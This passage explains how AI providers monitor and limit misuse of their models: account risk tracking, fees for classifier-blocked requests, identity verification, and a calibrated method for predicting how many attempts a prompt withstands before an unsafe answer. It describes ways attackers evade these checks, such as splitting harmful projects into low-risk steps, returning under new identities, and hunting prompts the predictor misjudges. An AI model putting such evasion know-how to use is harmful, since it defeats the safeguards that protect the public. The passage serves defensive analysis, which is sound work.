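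OpenAI tracks risk by account and can warn, restrict or ban a user, with expert review in some high-risk cases. Businesses that build on its models can label their requests with an identifier for each end user. This would make it easier for OpenAI to restrict one fraudster using an insurer's service instead of all the insurer's customers. OpenAI acknowledges that banned users may return under new identities, and that attackers may split a harmful project into steps that each look low-risk. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests, but it may detect an attack only after the model has answered some of them.

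Charging for blocked requests also makes repeated attempts more expensive. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that, for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the company now charges for such requests if they involve biology, distillation or frontier AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic says its false-alarm rates are lowest in these categories. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free.

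The charge for blocked requests is probably too small to stop a determined attacker. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 2,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20. An honest researcher who attached a 100,000-token document would pay $1 for each mistaken block. The charge matters more for attacks that need millions of attempts.

Identity checks let an operator give qualified people more access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a programme, and Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes can also make the remaining flags more likely to be correct. If verified professionals caused 3,000 of the 4,000 false alarms in the example and the operator stopped flagging their requests, 95 of the remaining 1,095 flags would be correct, or almost 9%. This assumes that none of the harmful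 requests came from verified users.

An identity check can confirm who someone is but not what they intend, so verified users still need monitoring. OpenAI expects its vetting to obstruct malicious users but not to stop all of them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has similarly admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors.

### Predicting the first unsafe answer

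An operator could set limits more precisely if it knew how many attempts a particular request was likely to withstand. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. Let *T* be the position of the first unsafe answer. If each answer is independently unsafe with probability *p*, then

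P(*T* ≥ *L*) = (1 − *p*)ᴸ⁻¹.

When *p* is 0.1% for a prompt, an operator could allow 105 attempts at it and accept a 10% chance of at least one unsafe answer.

In practice, *p* is unknown and answers may depend on earlier ones. The method trains a model to predict a safe number of attempts from the prompt's text, then uses held-out prompts to adjust the predictions so that they hold for, say, 90% of prompts. Because unsafe answers are rare, generating answers to every prompt until an unsafe one appears would take too long. The method therefore tests only some prompts, each chosen with a known probability, up to a predicted limit on attempts. It weights each tested prompt by the inverse of that probability, as the insurer does in its random checks of routed requests.

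Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings from a collection designed to measure toxic language. They generated about 30 million completions with a 1-billion-parameter language model and used an automatic classifier to label each one toxic or not. The method's coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every testing budget, while a simpler way of allocating tests gave invalid results when the budget was small.

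The formal guarantee can be looser than this. Coverage may fall below the target by up to √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of held-out prompts, γ is the largest weight and δ is the permitted chance that an unlucky calibration sample breaks the guarantee. With 20,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ at 5%, the guaranteed coverage for a 90% target is only about 72%.

The method allows answers to the same prompt to depend on one another, so it can cover an attack that adapts over several attempts. But new prompts and the attempts that follow them must come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the insurer calibrated the method on attacks by its own testers, the guarantee wouldn't cover a fraudster with a different strategy.

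The guarantee is also an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for their high predictions, so it may not hold for a router that keeps only those prompts. The insurer could recalibrate using only held-out prompts that pass a fixed routing rule. Even then, an attacker could look for harmful prompts that the method wrongly predicts will withstand many attempts.
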